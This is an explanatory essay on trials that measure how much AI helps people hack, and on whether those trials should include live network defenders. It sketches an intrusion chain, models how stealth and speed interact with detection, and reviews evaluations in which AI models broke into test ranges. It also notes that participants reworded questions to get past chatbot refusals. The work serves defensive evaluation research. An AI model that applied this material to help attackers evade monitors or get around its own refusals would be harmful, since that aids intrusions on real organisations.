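# Live network defenders in trials of AI-assisted hacking

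## What an uplift trial measures and what a live defender adds

A cyber uplift trial measures how much access to artificial intelligence (AI) improves people's hacking. The organisers recruit participants, randomly assign each of them to work with or without AI tools, give everyone the same hacking task on a practice network, and compare the two groups' performance. Governments and AI developers want the results to help them judge whether a new model would let more people carry out attacks and what safeguards it needs. In most of these trials so far, nobody has watched the network while the participants attacked it, but many companies pay people to watch their networks and remove intruders. Adding such defenders to a trial would make it more like a real attack, but would also make it more expensive and its result harder to interpret.

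### How the measurement works

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" in the usual way, as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Trials assign participants at random so that they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. If participants chose whether to use AI, the more skilled ones might all choose it, and their skill could explain their better results. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences, so AI access is the only systematic difference between them. The participants without AI form the control group. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and divided 157 people about equally between the two groups (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models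 for offensive cyberattacks*).

The result is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 30 of 100 participants finish the task with AI and 20 of 100 finish it without AI, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Organisers can also compare the number of steps completed or the time taken, and these measures may give different results. For example, AI might speed up people who would have succeeded anyway without raising the success rate.

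A lot then depends on what counts as success. The simplest task is a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), which Ghanem (2025) described in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The participant breaks into a vulnerable server, finds a hidden string of characters (the flag) and submits it. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one and marks the attempt right or wrong. This makes grading easy but gives no credit for getting most of the way, so evaluators often add checkpoints.

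A larger task needs a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for training or testing. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network), and the attacker must complete 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI uses the range to test AI models acting alone. These tests have no human participants or control group, so they don't measure uplift, but they are relevant here because they show how an AI attacker performs on a given kind of network.

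### One intrusion, step by step

A hypothetical small company has a web server open to the internet, a dozen office laptops and a file server that holds its customer records. An attacker wants the records.

The attacker starts with a scan, sending connection requests to many ports (the numbered openings at which a machine's programs accept traffic) to learn which machines answer and what software they run. Network monitoring software records which machines connect to each other and how much data passes between them. During a scan, it shows one address trying hundreds of ports in a minute. A defender can block that address, but most would ignore the scan because strangers scan internet-facing machines all day.

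The attacker then breaks into the web server, using a known flaw in an old program it runs to make the server execute commands. The evidence is now on the machine itself. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine, records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the machine from the network. Here it records the web program opening a command shell, which that program doesn't need to do in normal operation. A defender who notices can kill the process, take the server offline and patch the flaw.

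On the server, the attacker steals a password by copying it from memory, where an administrator's last login left it. EDR can raise an alert when an unfamiliar program reads that part of memory. The defender can then easily make the stolen password useless by resetting it.

If nobody resets the password, the attacker uses it to move to the file server. This step is hard to spot because the login is valid. The only unusual sign is that the web server has never before connected to the file server as an administrator at three in the morning. The defender can disable the account and isolate both machines.

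Finally, the attacker copies the customer records to a computer outside the company. Network monitoring shows a large transfer to an unknown address. The defender can cut the connection, but if the copying has already finished, they can do little except work out which records were taken.

A defensive action loses value quickly as an intrusion goes on. Resetting a password before the attacker's second login may stop the intrusion, but the same reset an hour later leaves the attacker on the file server. People who measure defence therefore record two times, both counted from the attacker's first action. Time to detection ends when a defender recognises the intrusion, and time to containment ends when the attacker can no longer proceed.

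On a practice network with no defender watching, a participant can scan noisily, guess fifty wrong passwords, take a break and return to find nothing changed. They score the same as someone who made no noise. Ghanem criticized capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges for this. He said that few of them model good monitoring, and that an AI agent's ability to avoid getting caught is "probably the first thing that I want to check".

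### The people on the defending side

An alert has no effect unless a person or program acts on it. In a larger organisation, alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), whose staff monitor them, investigate and respond. Detection, investigation and containment are separate jobs. Detection means recognising that activity may be an intrusion. Investigation means finding out whether it is one, and which machines and accounts the attacker controls. Containment means removing the attacker's ability to continue.

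A SOC can do one of these well and still fail to stop the attacker. The alert about the stolen password may sit unread among a thousand others. An analyst may read it and decide that an administrator was running a backup. Or the team may isolate the web server promptly without noticing that the attacker has already logged in elsewhere. Containment can also disrupt the business, since taking the web server offline may close the company's online shop. A careful analyst therefore investigates first, while the attacker keeps working.

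Security exercises name their teams by colour. The *blue team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group that defends an organisation's systems against mock attackers, called the red team. NIST's *White Team* entry describes the referees, who enforce the rules and score the teams. In a typical uplift trial, the participants are the red team, the organisers are the white team, and there is no blue team.

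Under NIST's definition, a blue team defends over a significant period of time and in a representative operational context. A trial would struggle to meet that standard, because it might last only a working day and its defenders might never have seen the network before. According to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the red team exists to improve an organisation's security by demonstrating the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. Because an uplift trial is meant to measure the attackers instead, it would need to adapt existing exercise formats somewhat, including the purple-team exercise, in which attackers and defenders share what they did and saw.

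In the glossary, "blue team" can also mean specialists who examine a customer's network for weaknesses and recommend fixes, often before any red team arrives. Their work improves the network's design but does not provide anyone to monitor it for attacks.

### Five levels of defence

The word "defended" covers several arrangements, and a result from one is weak evidence about another. The table sorts them by what happens when the attacker in the example tries to steal the administrator's password.

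| Level | What the attacker faces | What follows the attempted theft |
|---|---|---|
| Passive target | A vulnerable system that changes only when the attacker acts on it and that nobody watches | The theft works, and nothing follows |
| Hardened target | A system with strong security settings and current patches, whether or not anyone watches it | The theft may fail; if nobody is watching, the attacker can keep trying |
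| Activity recorded but unanswered | Logs, perhaps with alerts, that nobody acts on during the attack | The theft works, and researchers can count the alert afterwards |
| Automated protection | Software that raises alerts or blocks actions by rule or model, with no person or AI agent investigating or responding | The software may stop the attacker's tool; the attacker can try a different one |
| Live defender | A person, team or AI agent that watches the network during the trial and can act against the attacker | The defender may reset the password, isolate the server and search for other footholds |

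Hardening is a property of the system, while the last three rows concern what happens around it, so the rows are not quite successive levels. A network may be well built with nobody watching it, or badly built with an excellent SOC.

"The Last Ones" is a passive target, since AISI describes its ranges as having no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark that tests AI models against real phones, databases and hosted services, keeps what Irregular calls their "defenses". Irregular uses the word for hardening, such as platform protections, authentication and sandboxing (running a program inside a restricted space), and it does not imply a human defender.

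It is easier to add recording to a trial than to add a defender who responds. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), participants spent two days trying to enter a small business network and take valuable data while the experimenters continuously collected system, network and behavioural data. Such records let researchers measure noisiness, meaning how much alert-raising activity an intrusion produces, even when nobody can interrupt it. By contrast, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in a contest where the defending side also had to keep its services available. Attackers there faced an opponent that could change the network during the attack.

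Coverage of a December 2026 test shows how confusing the vocabulary can be. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, a new range with no deliberately planted route to compromise. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) called the network "heavily protected" but noted further down that it had no active defenders. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, called the same network "weakly defended". That phrase seems to have been carried over from an older range, "The Last Ones", since Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes it as a description of that range.

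According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had strong security settings and automated endpoint protection, but no security operations centre and no incident response by a human or an AI. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

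Any claim about a "defended" network can be checked the same way, by asking who could have acted against the attacker during the attack. The test has a defended condition only if someone could have. An undefended condition uses the same task without a live defender.

### Whether to add a live defender

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND concluded that evaluations should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. An AI agent had already solved every challenge from their earlier trial in under an hour each. The researchers added that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of offence alone doesn't measure.

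AISI had faced a related limit in April, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic. AISI's ranges had no defenders, so it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It also expected that environments without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

Evaluators could try to address that last worry by making the network harder without adding a defender. Zero Energy is a discouraging precedent. Anews reports that researchers spent five months developing it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" it at the first attempt. A configuration error helped them by letting them reach internal services that they should have had to work towards. Even so, hardening alone seems to have given AISI very little time before models could beat the test.

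The RAND team acknowledges that the tests it proposes, which include active defenders, are significantly more complex and expensive to construct, and that their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Ghanem said the people who could build realistic ranges are mostly busy defending real systems, which he thought was probably a good thing.

That dependence on skill is the main argument against using a live defender. A passive target is the same for every participant, and the organisers can reset it and reuse it the next year. A human defender may be more alert on Monday than on Friday, in which case the participants assigned to Monday will do worse for reasons unrelated to AI. The passive target is also arguably the more cautious test. If people with AI cannot finish an attack when nobody is trying to stop them, they will probably not finish it against a competent SOC.

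Researchers who study chemical and biological risks use similar reasoning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) reports that most interviewees wanted participants in tests of maximal capability to be familiar with AI tools or trained in them, and adds that such tests may require models with their safeguards removed. Leaving the defender out of a hacking trial likewise removes an obstacle, so that the trial can measure the most an attacker could do.

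This argument is sound for success rates, but uplift is the difference between the success rates of people with and without the AI. A defender can stop attackers in both groups and may stop more in one than in the other, so a trial that overstates how often people succeed could still understate how much the AI helped them.

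## How a defender can change the measured uplift

Organisers who run the same task with and without a live defender get two results:

undefended uplift = undefended success with AI − undefended success without AI

defended uplift = defended success with AI − defended success without AI

The two can differ a lot, and one can be positive while the other is negative. If a trial reports only "the uplift", readers have to guess which one it measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word doesn't specify the estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate.

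### The chance of finishing first

To succeed against a live defender, an attacker has to be capable of the task and has to finish it before the defender stops them. If these are independent, their probabilities multiply:

defended success = undefended success × chance that the defender does not stop the attacker first

Call that last factor the survival chance. Write a₀ and a₁ for undefended success without and with AI, and s₀ and s₁ for the matching survival chances. Then:

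defended uplift = a₁s₁ − a₀s₀ = s₁(a₁ − a₀) + a₀(s₁ − s₀)

The term s₁(a₁ − a₀) is the undefended uplift, reduced because the defender stops some of the people with AI. The term a₀(s₁ − s₀) is the AI's effect on survival. On a passive target, both survival chances equal 1, so this term is zero. AI helps against a defender only if a₁/a₀ is larger than s₀/s₁. For example, an AI that doubles undefended success but cuts the survival chance to a third leaves the attacker worse off than having no AI.

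Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, built a simulation on much the same idea for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy. A countdown timer represents all the work of reaching the target, and the model repeatedly tests whether the defender detects the intruder before time runs out. They assume that an undetected intruder always reaches the target, so the success rate without a defender is 100% and the outcome depends only on detection. They found that intrusions ended very quickly unless intruders were several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders were at detecting them. This is because even a small chance of detection adds up over many tests.

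The lengths of intrusions in the model followed the same distribution as those in data on real intrusions. This gives some support for treating an intrusion as a race against time, but organisers would still need to measure how long an attacker has on their own range.

### A noisy AI

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose that 10% of people finish a task on a passive target without AI and 30% finish it with AI, an undefended uplift of 20 percentage points. Now add a defender, and give each action a 2% chance of getting the attacker stopped. People without AI take 30 actions. People with AI take 120, because the AI tries many things that don't work. The chance of surviving n actions is 0.98ⁿ, so defended success is:

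without AI: 0.10 × 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.10 × 0.545 ≈ 5.5%

with AI: 0.30 × 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30 × 0.089 ≈ 2.7%

The uplift is now about −2.8 points. AI tripled the undefended success rate but cut the survival chance to about a sixth. With these numbers, the uplift falls to zero at about 84 actions, and beyond that AI users would do better without the AI.

The result depends heavily on how good the defender is:

| Chance per action of being stopped | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift (points) |
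|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (passive target) | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 16.4% | +7.8 |
| 1% | 7.4% | 9.0% | +1.6 |
| 2% | 5.5% | 2.7% | −2.8 |
| 5% | 2.15% | 0.06% | −2.1 |

The uplift changes sign at a chance of about 1.2% per action. In the last row it moves back towards zero, because a defender this good stops almost everyone.

### A fast AI

Now suppose the AI mostly saves time. On a passive target 90% of people finish without AI and 95% with it, so the undefended uplift is only 5 points. The attack takes 6 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. The defender's time to containment follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours, which means that the chance of containment in the next minute is the same however long the attacker has been inside. The chance of surviving t hours is then e^(−t/2), and defended success is:

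without AI: 0.90 × e^(−3) ≈ 0.90 × 0.050 ≈ 4.5%

with AI: 0.95 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.95 × 0.607 ≈ 58%

The uplift has grown from 5 points to about 53, and about 50 of those points come from the survival term. A trial on the passive target would have measured a small gain, perhaps too small to distinguish from chance.

Again the defender matters:

| Mean time to containment | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift (points) |
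|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| 24 hours | 70% | 91% | +21 |
| 2 hours | 4.5% | 58% | +53 |
| 30 minutes | about 0 | 13% | +13 |
| 10 minutes | about 0 | 0.2% | +0.2 |

Uplift is largest against a middling defender, who is quick enough to catch the slow attackers and too slow to catch the fast ones.

There is a little real evidence on speed. Aguirre and colleagues found that, among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and because the comparison covers only people who finished, the groups may differ in other ways despite random assignment. But even a modest gain in speed would matter against the hypothetical 2-hour defender. Making a 6-hour attack 1.4 times faster raises the survival chance from 5% to about 12%, and making it 2.2 times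 faster raises it to about 26%.

Both tables bear out the warning from Sperisen and colleagues that a defended result depends on the defenders' skill. The rules that bind the defender matter too. In *Cybersecurity AI*, defending agents patched successfully 54.3% of the time while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' lead disappeared under operational constraints. (Patching and breaking in are different jobs, so the lead was hard to interpret anyway.)

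Leaving the defender out doesn't avoid the problem, because it sets the defender's skill to zero. That corresponds to the top row of each table, which is no more neutral than the others. Organisers can at least publish the defender's measured times to detection and containment, so that readers know roughly which row applies to the trial. This is only a partial solution, because one defending team gives results for only one row, and filling in the rest means relying on a model like the one above.

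### When the multiplication fails

The formula assumes that the defender is as likely to stop people who could finish the task as people who couldn't. This will often be false, because skilled attackers tend to find the way in with fewer attempts, which gives the defender less activity to notice.

This can change the sign of the uplift. Suppose the AI group in the noisy example still averages 120 actions, but the 30% who would finish take 50 each and the other 70% take 150. Defended success with AI is then 0.30 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 10.9%. If everyone without AI still takes 30 actions, the uplift is about +5.5 points instead of −2.8. The defender stops many noisy people in the AI group, but most of them would have failed anyway. Organisers who want to predict a defended result from the logs of an undefended trial should therefore count the actions in successful attempts, because the group average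 may mislead them. The average can also make defended success look too high, if the people who finish are the ones who keep guessing longest.

Independence also fails when the defender changes the task. Resetting a password can throw out one attacker and close the only route that another would have found later. Participants may also attack differently if they know that someone is watching, and then their success rate on the passive target is the wrong number to start from.

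Each example also makes the defender's chances depend on only one factor. They rise with every action in one example and with every hour in the other. An AI agent that takes four times as many actions in a sixth of the time looks bad on the first measure and good on the second. A real defender's chances probably depend on both, since more actions raise more alerts but people need time to read them. A burst of 120 actions in ten minutes might alert the whole SOC and still be over before anyone has isolated a machine. AISI allowed for both stealth and speed when it wrote, as Mathur quotes it, that a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" any security team that was monitoring and responding.

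### Does a passive target give a safe upper bound?

The argument for treating a passive target as the cautious test was that people who can't finish an attack unopposed won't finish it against a competent SOC. This holds for success rates as long as the defender only removes options. The chance that an attack survives the defender can't exceed 1, so neither group can have a higher success rate with a defender than without one.

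A defender can occasionally give the attacker new options. An administrator who logs in to investigate an alert may leave a password in the memory of a machine the attacker controls, and security software can have exploitable flaws. Participants may also work more carefully, and so do better, when they know that somebody is watching. These exceptions are probably uncommon enough that the bound is a reasonable guide for success rates.

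A trial without a defender does not always show the worst case for uplift. In the fast example, uplift was 5 points without a defender and 53 points with one. A government that treated 5 points as the worst case would have badly underestimated the uplift, which is the kind of error a safety test is supposed to prevent.

A passive target still gives a weaker bound. Defended uplift can't be higher than a₁, the undefended success rate with AI, because in the best case for the AI the defender stops everyone without it and no one with it. By the same reasoning, defended uplift can't be lower than −a₀, where a₀ is the undefended success rate without AI. In the noisy example the range is −10 to +30 points, which is somewhat useful, but in the fast example it is −90 to +95, which is too wide to be of much use.

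The weaker bound is most useful when nearly everyone fails. Aguirre and colleagues report that nearly all participants in the RAND trial failed to complete the harder attack chains, with or without AI. A live defender who only removed options could not have produced a large uplift in completions of those chains, so the trial lost little on that measure by not including one.

But this situation is becoming rare. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model, acting alone, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy in every completed run. A person who can hand the whole job to such a model presumably has an undefended success rate near 100% too. The bound then allows any defended success rate from 0 to 100%.

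A perfect score also hides differences between attackers, as AISI had expected in April. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so success rates distinguished it from the two newer models, but not those two from each other. According to Help Net Security, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With these medians and a hypothetical defender who takes 24 hours on average to contain an intrusion, the formula gives success rates of about 53% and 17%. This is only an illustration, since neither model was racing a defender and either might have worked differently if it had been.

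Some evaluators will reply that they are measuring capability, not predicting how often real attacks will succeed. AISI seems to have had this aim with Zero Energy. It ran the models with their safeguards disabled and said the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is compatible with the upper-bound argument because the two concern different quantities. The score is a floor on what the models could do with a larger budget, better software around them or a human steering them, and a ceiling on how often the same attackers, with the same resources, would succeed if a defender took options away. Treating it as a ceiling on future attacks requires assuming that attackers won't get better at using the model.

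A passive target works well for testing whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a well-built network, and adding a defender would make that result harder to interpret. But stealth and speed are also capabilities. Stealth doesn't improve the score against a passive target, and neither does speed if the trial scores only completion. An evaluator who cares about these capabilities needs a target where they affect the outcome.

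### What passive targets miss

The formula reduces everything a defender does to one survival chance. In practice, a defender affects attackers in several ways, and AI may help attackers deal with some of these and make others worse for them.

The most obvious way a defender can change the measured uplift is by putting the attacker under time pressure. Against a passive target, the only time limit is the trial's own deadline. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the time an attack takes among the defender's advantages. Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that AI substantially reduces an attacker's "dwell time", the time they must stay undetected inside a system to do serious damage. They cite a security company's demonstration in which an AI agent framework stole data orders of magnitude faster than in similar attacks before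 AI. If they are right, a trial without time pressure doesn't measure one of the main advantages AI gives an attacker.

Trials with passive targets also penalise failed attempts too lightly. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds, whereas on a watched network it may end the whole intrusion. Adding a defender should therefore reduce the measured uplift from an AI that gives confident but wrong advice, perhaps most of all for novices, who can't tell which suggestions are bad. But a trial could easily penalise failure too heavily. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the technical problems of AI systems favour attackers, because attackers lose less from a failure than defenders do. A criminal thrown out by one company can try another the next morning. A trial removes that option if it permanently excludes participants once the defender catches them.

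The measured uplift also depends on whether attackers can try again after being stopped. In Spey and Rogozinski's model, a defender who detects an intruder can neutralise its offensive weapon, and the intruder has to start again with a new one. The worked examples treated being stopped as final. If attackers in the fast example got three independent tries, each with the same chance of success, they would succeed about 13% of the time without AI and 92% with it, and the uplift would grow from 53 points to about 80. Those assumptions are generous to the attackers, since a sensible defender would fix the hole after the first try.

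Murphy and Stone expect AI to let attackers quickly develop several exploits for one target, so that a single patch no longer stops them. Attackers don't need a spare exploit on a passive target, because the first one keeps working. A defender who removes most of an intruder's changes but misses one may also leave a shortcut for the next attempt. Sperisen and colleagues saw an AI model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved it time and money.

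Attackers who expect a response also behave more cautiously. The skilled intruders in Spey and Rogozinski's model estimate the risk of detection before each action and reduce that risk if it is too high, while unskilled ones carry on. An AI could narrow this gap by warning a novice that a scan will raise alerts, or widen it by running the scan without asking. Either effect is hard to see on a range where alerts have no consequences. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on five studies with human subjects and concludes that research on hackers' behaviour needs highly realistic, well-instrumented testbeds. The paper is about attackers' mental limits, not live defenders, so its support is only indirect.

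Even a trial with live defenders mostly can't measure deterrence, where someone decides not to attack at all, because the organisers have given participants permission and told them what to attack. Murphy and Stone think that the threat of prosecution currently holds attackers back, and that AI will weaken it by hiding the habits and reused tools that investigators rely on to identify people. A trial can't test this if its participants can't be prosecuted.

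Decoys are fake accounts, files or machines that no employee has any reason to touch, so contact with one is a strong sign of an intruder. An organiser can put decoys on a passive target, but there they only waste the attacker's time. A live defender who sees someone open a decoy file called "admin passwords" may end the attack immediately. An AI agent that reads every file it can find might fall for more decoys than a person would, or it might recognise them and warn its user.

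Finally, human defenders will look for a trick they have seen before, whereas in a passive trial the same trick works as well for the hundredth participant as for the first. If an AI gives many participants the same plan, the defenders may learn to recognise it, and the AI group's advantage would shrink as the trial went on. This is realistic, because companies do learn from attacks, but it is another reason why participants' results would depend on when they took part. Murphy and Stone expect that AI will eventually give defenders a decisive advantage at spotting suspicious network activity, provided that they invest in it.

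These effects can raise or lower the measured uplift. Time pressure and repeated access seem likely to increase the uplift from a fast AI, while decoys and failures with serious consequences reduce the uplift from a careless one. So there is no standard correction for estimating the uplift against a live defender from a trial without one.

### Organisations that nobody watches

The best argument for a passive target is that many real targets resemble one. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that rely on old software, understaff their security and apply patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. They add that some firms don't use standard intrusion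 detection software.

They argue that small, badly protected firms have survived mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. Most stages of an attack needed a capable person, and capable people had more profitable targets or well-paid legitimate jobs. If AI does more of the work, these firms become worth attacking. A trial with an excellent SOC would not measure this risk.

Security staff may also fail to notice an attack. The credit reporting company Equifax had an executive responsible for security, a staffed IT department and regular audits. In 2017 attackers got in through an old web application that the company had failed to patch, and Equifax took 76 days to identify the unusual traffic and shut the application down. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. With a mean time to containment of 76 days, the fast example gives an uplift of a little over 5 points, almost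 exactly the undefended figure, so a trial with a passive target measures uplift accurately for a defender that slow.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh noted that even Zero Energy's simulated network might be more secure than many live ones.

This is a strong reason to keep an undefended condition, but a weaker reason to test only that condition. The survey figures cover patching, passwords and training, not how many firms have someone watching their alerts. Plenty of firms do, probably including many of the banks, hospitals and utilities where a break-in would do the most damage, and results from a passive target can't represent them.

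If organisers had both results, they could combine them. Let w be the share of attacks that fall on watched networks:

average uplift = w × defended uplift + (1 − w) × undefended uplift

With the invented numbers from the noisy example, average uplift is about +8.6 points if half of all attacks fall on watched networks. It stays positive until that share, w, reaches about 88%. So an AI that makes people worse at attacking a well-defended bank could still make attacks more successful overall, because so many other targets are easy.

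The right value of w is hard to know, and AI may itself change it. It depends on the share of attacks that face a defender, and attackers choose their targets. An attacker whose AI is noisy has good reason to avoid companies with a good SOC and look for ones without. An attacker with a fast and quiet AI might go after bigger targets than before. Participants in a trial attack whatever network the organisers give them, so even a trial with both conditions would not show how attackers choose.

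A trial that gives each participant one network also wouldn't measure the number of attacks, which is a large part of Murphy and Stone's concern. Suppose a criminal breaks into one in ten of the small firms they try, with or without AI, but AI gives them time to try 200 firms a year instead of 20. They would have 20 victims a year instead of 2, but the trial would measure no uplift in success rate.

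## Experiments with human attackers

RAND's trial gave half of its participants AI and tested everyone on the same hacking challenges. Researchers who study cyber deception, which means misleading intruders about the network they are in, have instead changed the network's defences and measured the effect on human attackers. They did not study AI help. None of these experiments had a live defender, but together they have tried out most of the other parts of an uplift trial that includes one.

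### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it in May 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. One measure was whether participants could complete three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a finished attack.

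Participants in the AI group used some of the best chatbots available at the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot can explain a tool or write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but the participant still has to run it, read the output and decide what to do next.

The AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the chains. Uplift was mostly not statistically significant in any skill tier, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Other studies have also found that AI helps less skilled people more, but Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence for this limited. If about half of the participants were novices, the 18-point figure compares two groups of roughly 40 people,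 and a gap that size can appear by chance in groups that small. The difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the chance error from both tiers.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on with the rest of the chain. On a monitored network, this could work against novices, because those who carry on also create more activity for defenders to detect. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers, and a trial with a live defender could test whether that persistence helps attackers succeed.

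The uncertain gains in speed, 2.2-fold for novices and 1.4-fold for technical participants, might have been larger if the models had answered every question. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. A live defender would make these delays riskier for an attacker who had already broken in, because the defender could be looking for them while they reworded questions. A developer's safeguards might therefore be more effective in a trial with a defender than they were in RAND's trial.

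### The same challenges with an AI agent

By the time RAND published the trial, the models in it were out of date. Sperisen and colleagues also tested an AI agent on the same challenges. They used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands itself, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent needed under an hour for each challenge, while the participants had eight hours, and the model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and they intervened only a little, to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

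This experiment had no control group, so it was not a second uplift trial. It also changed both the model and the way people used it, so it can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of letting the model do the work.

This hardly matters for judging the challenges, though. Suppose RAND repeated the trial and gave Claude Code to half of the participants. Anyone who managed to install it could probably finish every chain, while nearly everyone without AI would still fail the hard ones. Uplift on the hard chains would go from almost nothing to nearly 100 points, and no later model could raise it much further.

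Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag challenges may be approaching this kind of saturation, which is partly why they call for active defenders. They also want tests to account for AI's help to defenders. To measure that help, organisers would have to run the trial both with and without AI for the human defender, which would double the number of defended conditions.

### The Tularosa study

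In *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional red-teamers. Each worked alone against an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into one failed. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network and told the others nothing about it.

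Crossing the decoys with the warning gave four groups. The results come from Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*:

| | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
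| EternalBlue alerts, average per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, whole group | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

EternalBlue is a well-known exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, which the researchers had left unpatched on several machines. The alerts in the table are for attempts to use it against real machines.

Participants made less progress when the network had decoys. They reported fewer successful exploits and made fewer attempts on real machines. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers found evidence that 13 people without decoys had taken valuable files, compared with 6 people with decoys, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance.

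The group with decoys and a warning raised the fewest EternalBlue alerts, but these attackers had also made the least progress and launched fewer attacks on real machines. Researchers who compared alerts between people with and without AI in an uplift trial could mistake a lack of progress for stealth unless they also compared how far each group got.

The warning did not help people avoid the decoys. Participants who faced decoys and received a warning aimed Metasploit, a common attack toolkit, at twice as many decoys as those who faced decoys without a warning (an average of 3.4 against 1.7). One of the warned participants wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". That participant was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, though some people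 blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist.

What organisers tell participants can change how they attack. If organisers tell only the people facing a defender that someone is watching, the trial will measure the combined effect of the defender and the announcement. Telling everyone that there may be a defender would give both groups the same briefing, but those without one might then be cautious for no reason, and their results would no longer show how people attack a network they know is unwatched.

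The decoys also revealed attackers early. Participants set off their first decoy alert after an average of 21 minutes if they had not been warned and 12 minutes if they had, and all of them did so before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. They took more than two hours on average to aim Metasploit at their first real machine. Judging by these averages, a defender who acted on the first decoy alert would have had at least an hour and a half to lock the intruder out.

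That estimate is probably generous. Half of the machines on the network were decoys, so a broad scan was bound to touch some. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also note that the lack of real consequences may have made some participants less cautious. Attackers who expected a defender to throw them out might have scanned more slowly.

The study had no human defenders and no live intrusion detection. The researchers recorded the network traffic and later replayed it through Suricata, a program that raises alerts on suspicious traffic, so nobody could act on the alerts during the trial. Replaying traffic is an easy way to find out what a detection tool might have noticed, and it works for any trial that keeps its traffic. But it can't show what the attacker would have done if a stolen password had stopped working.

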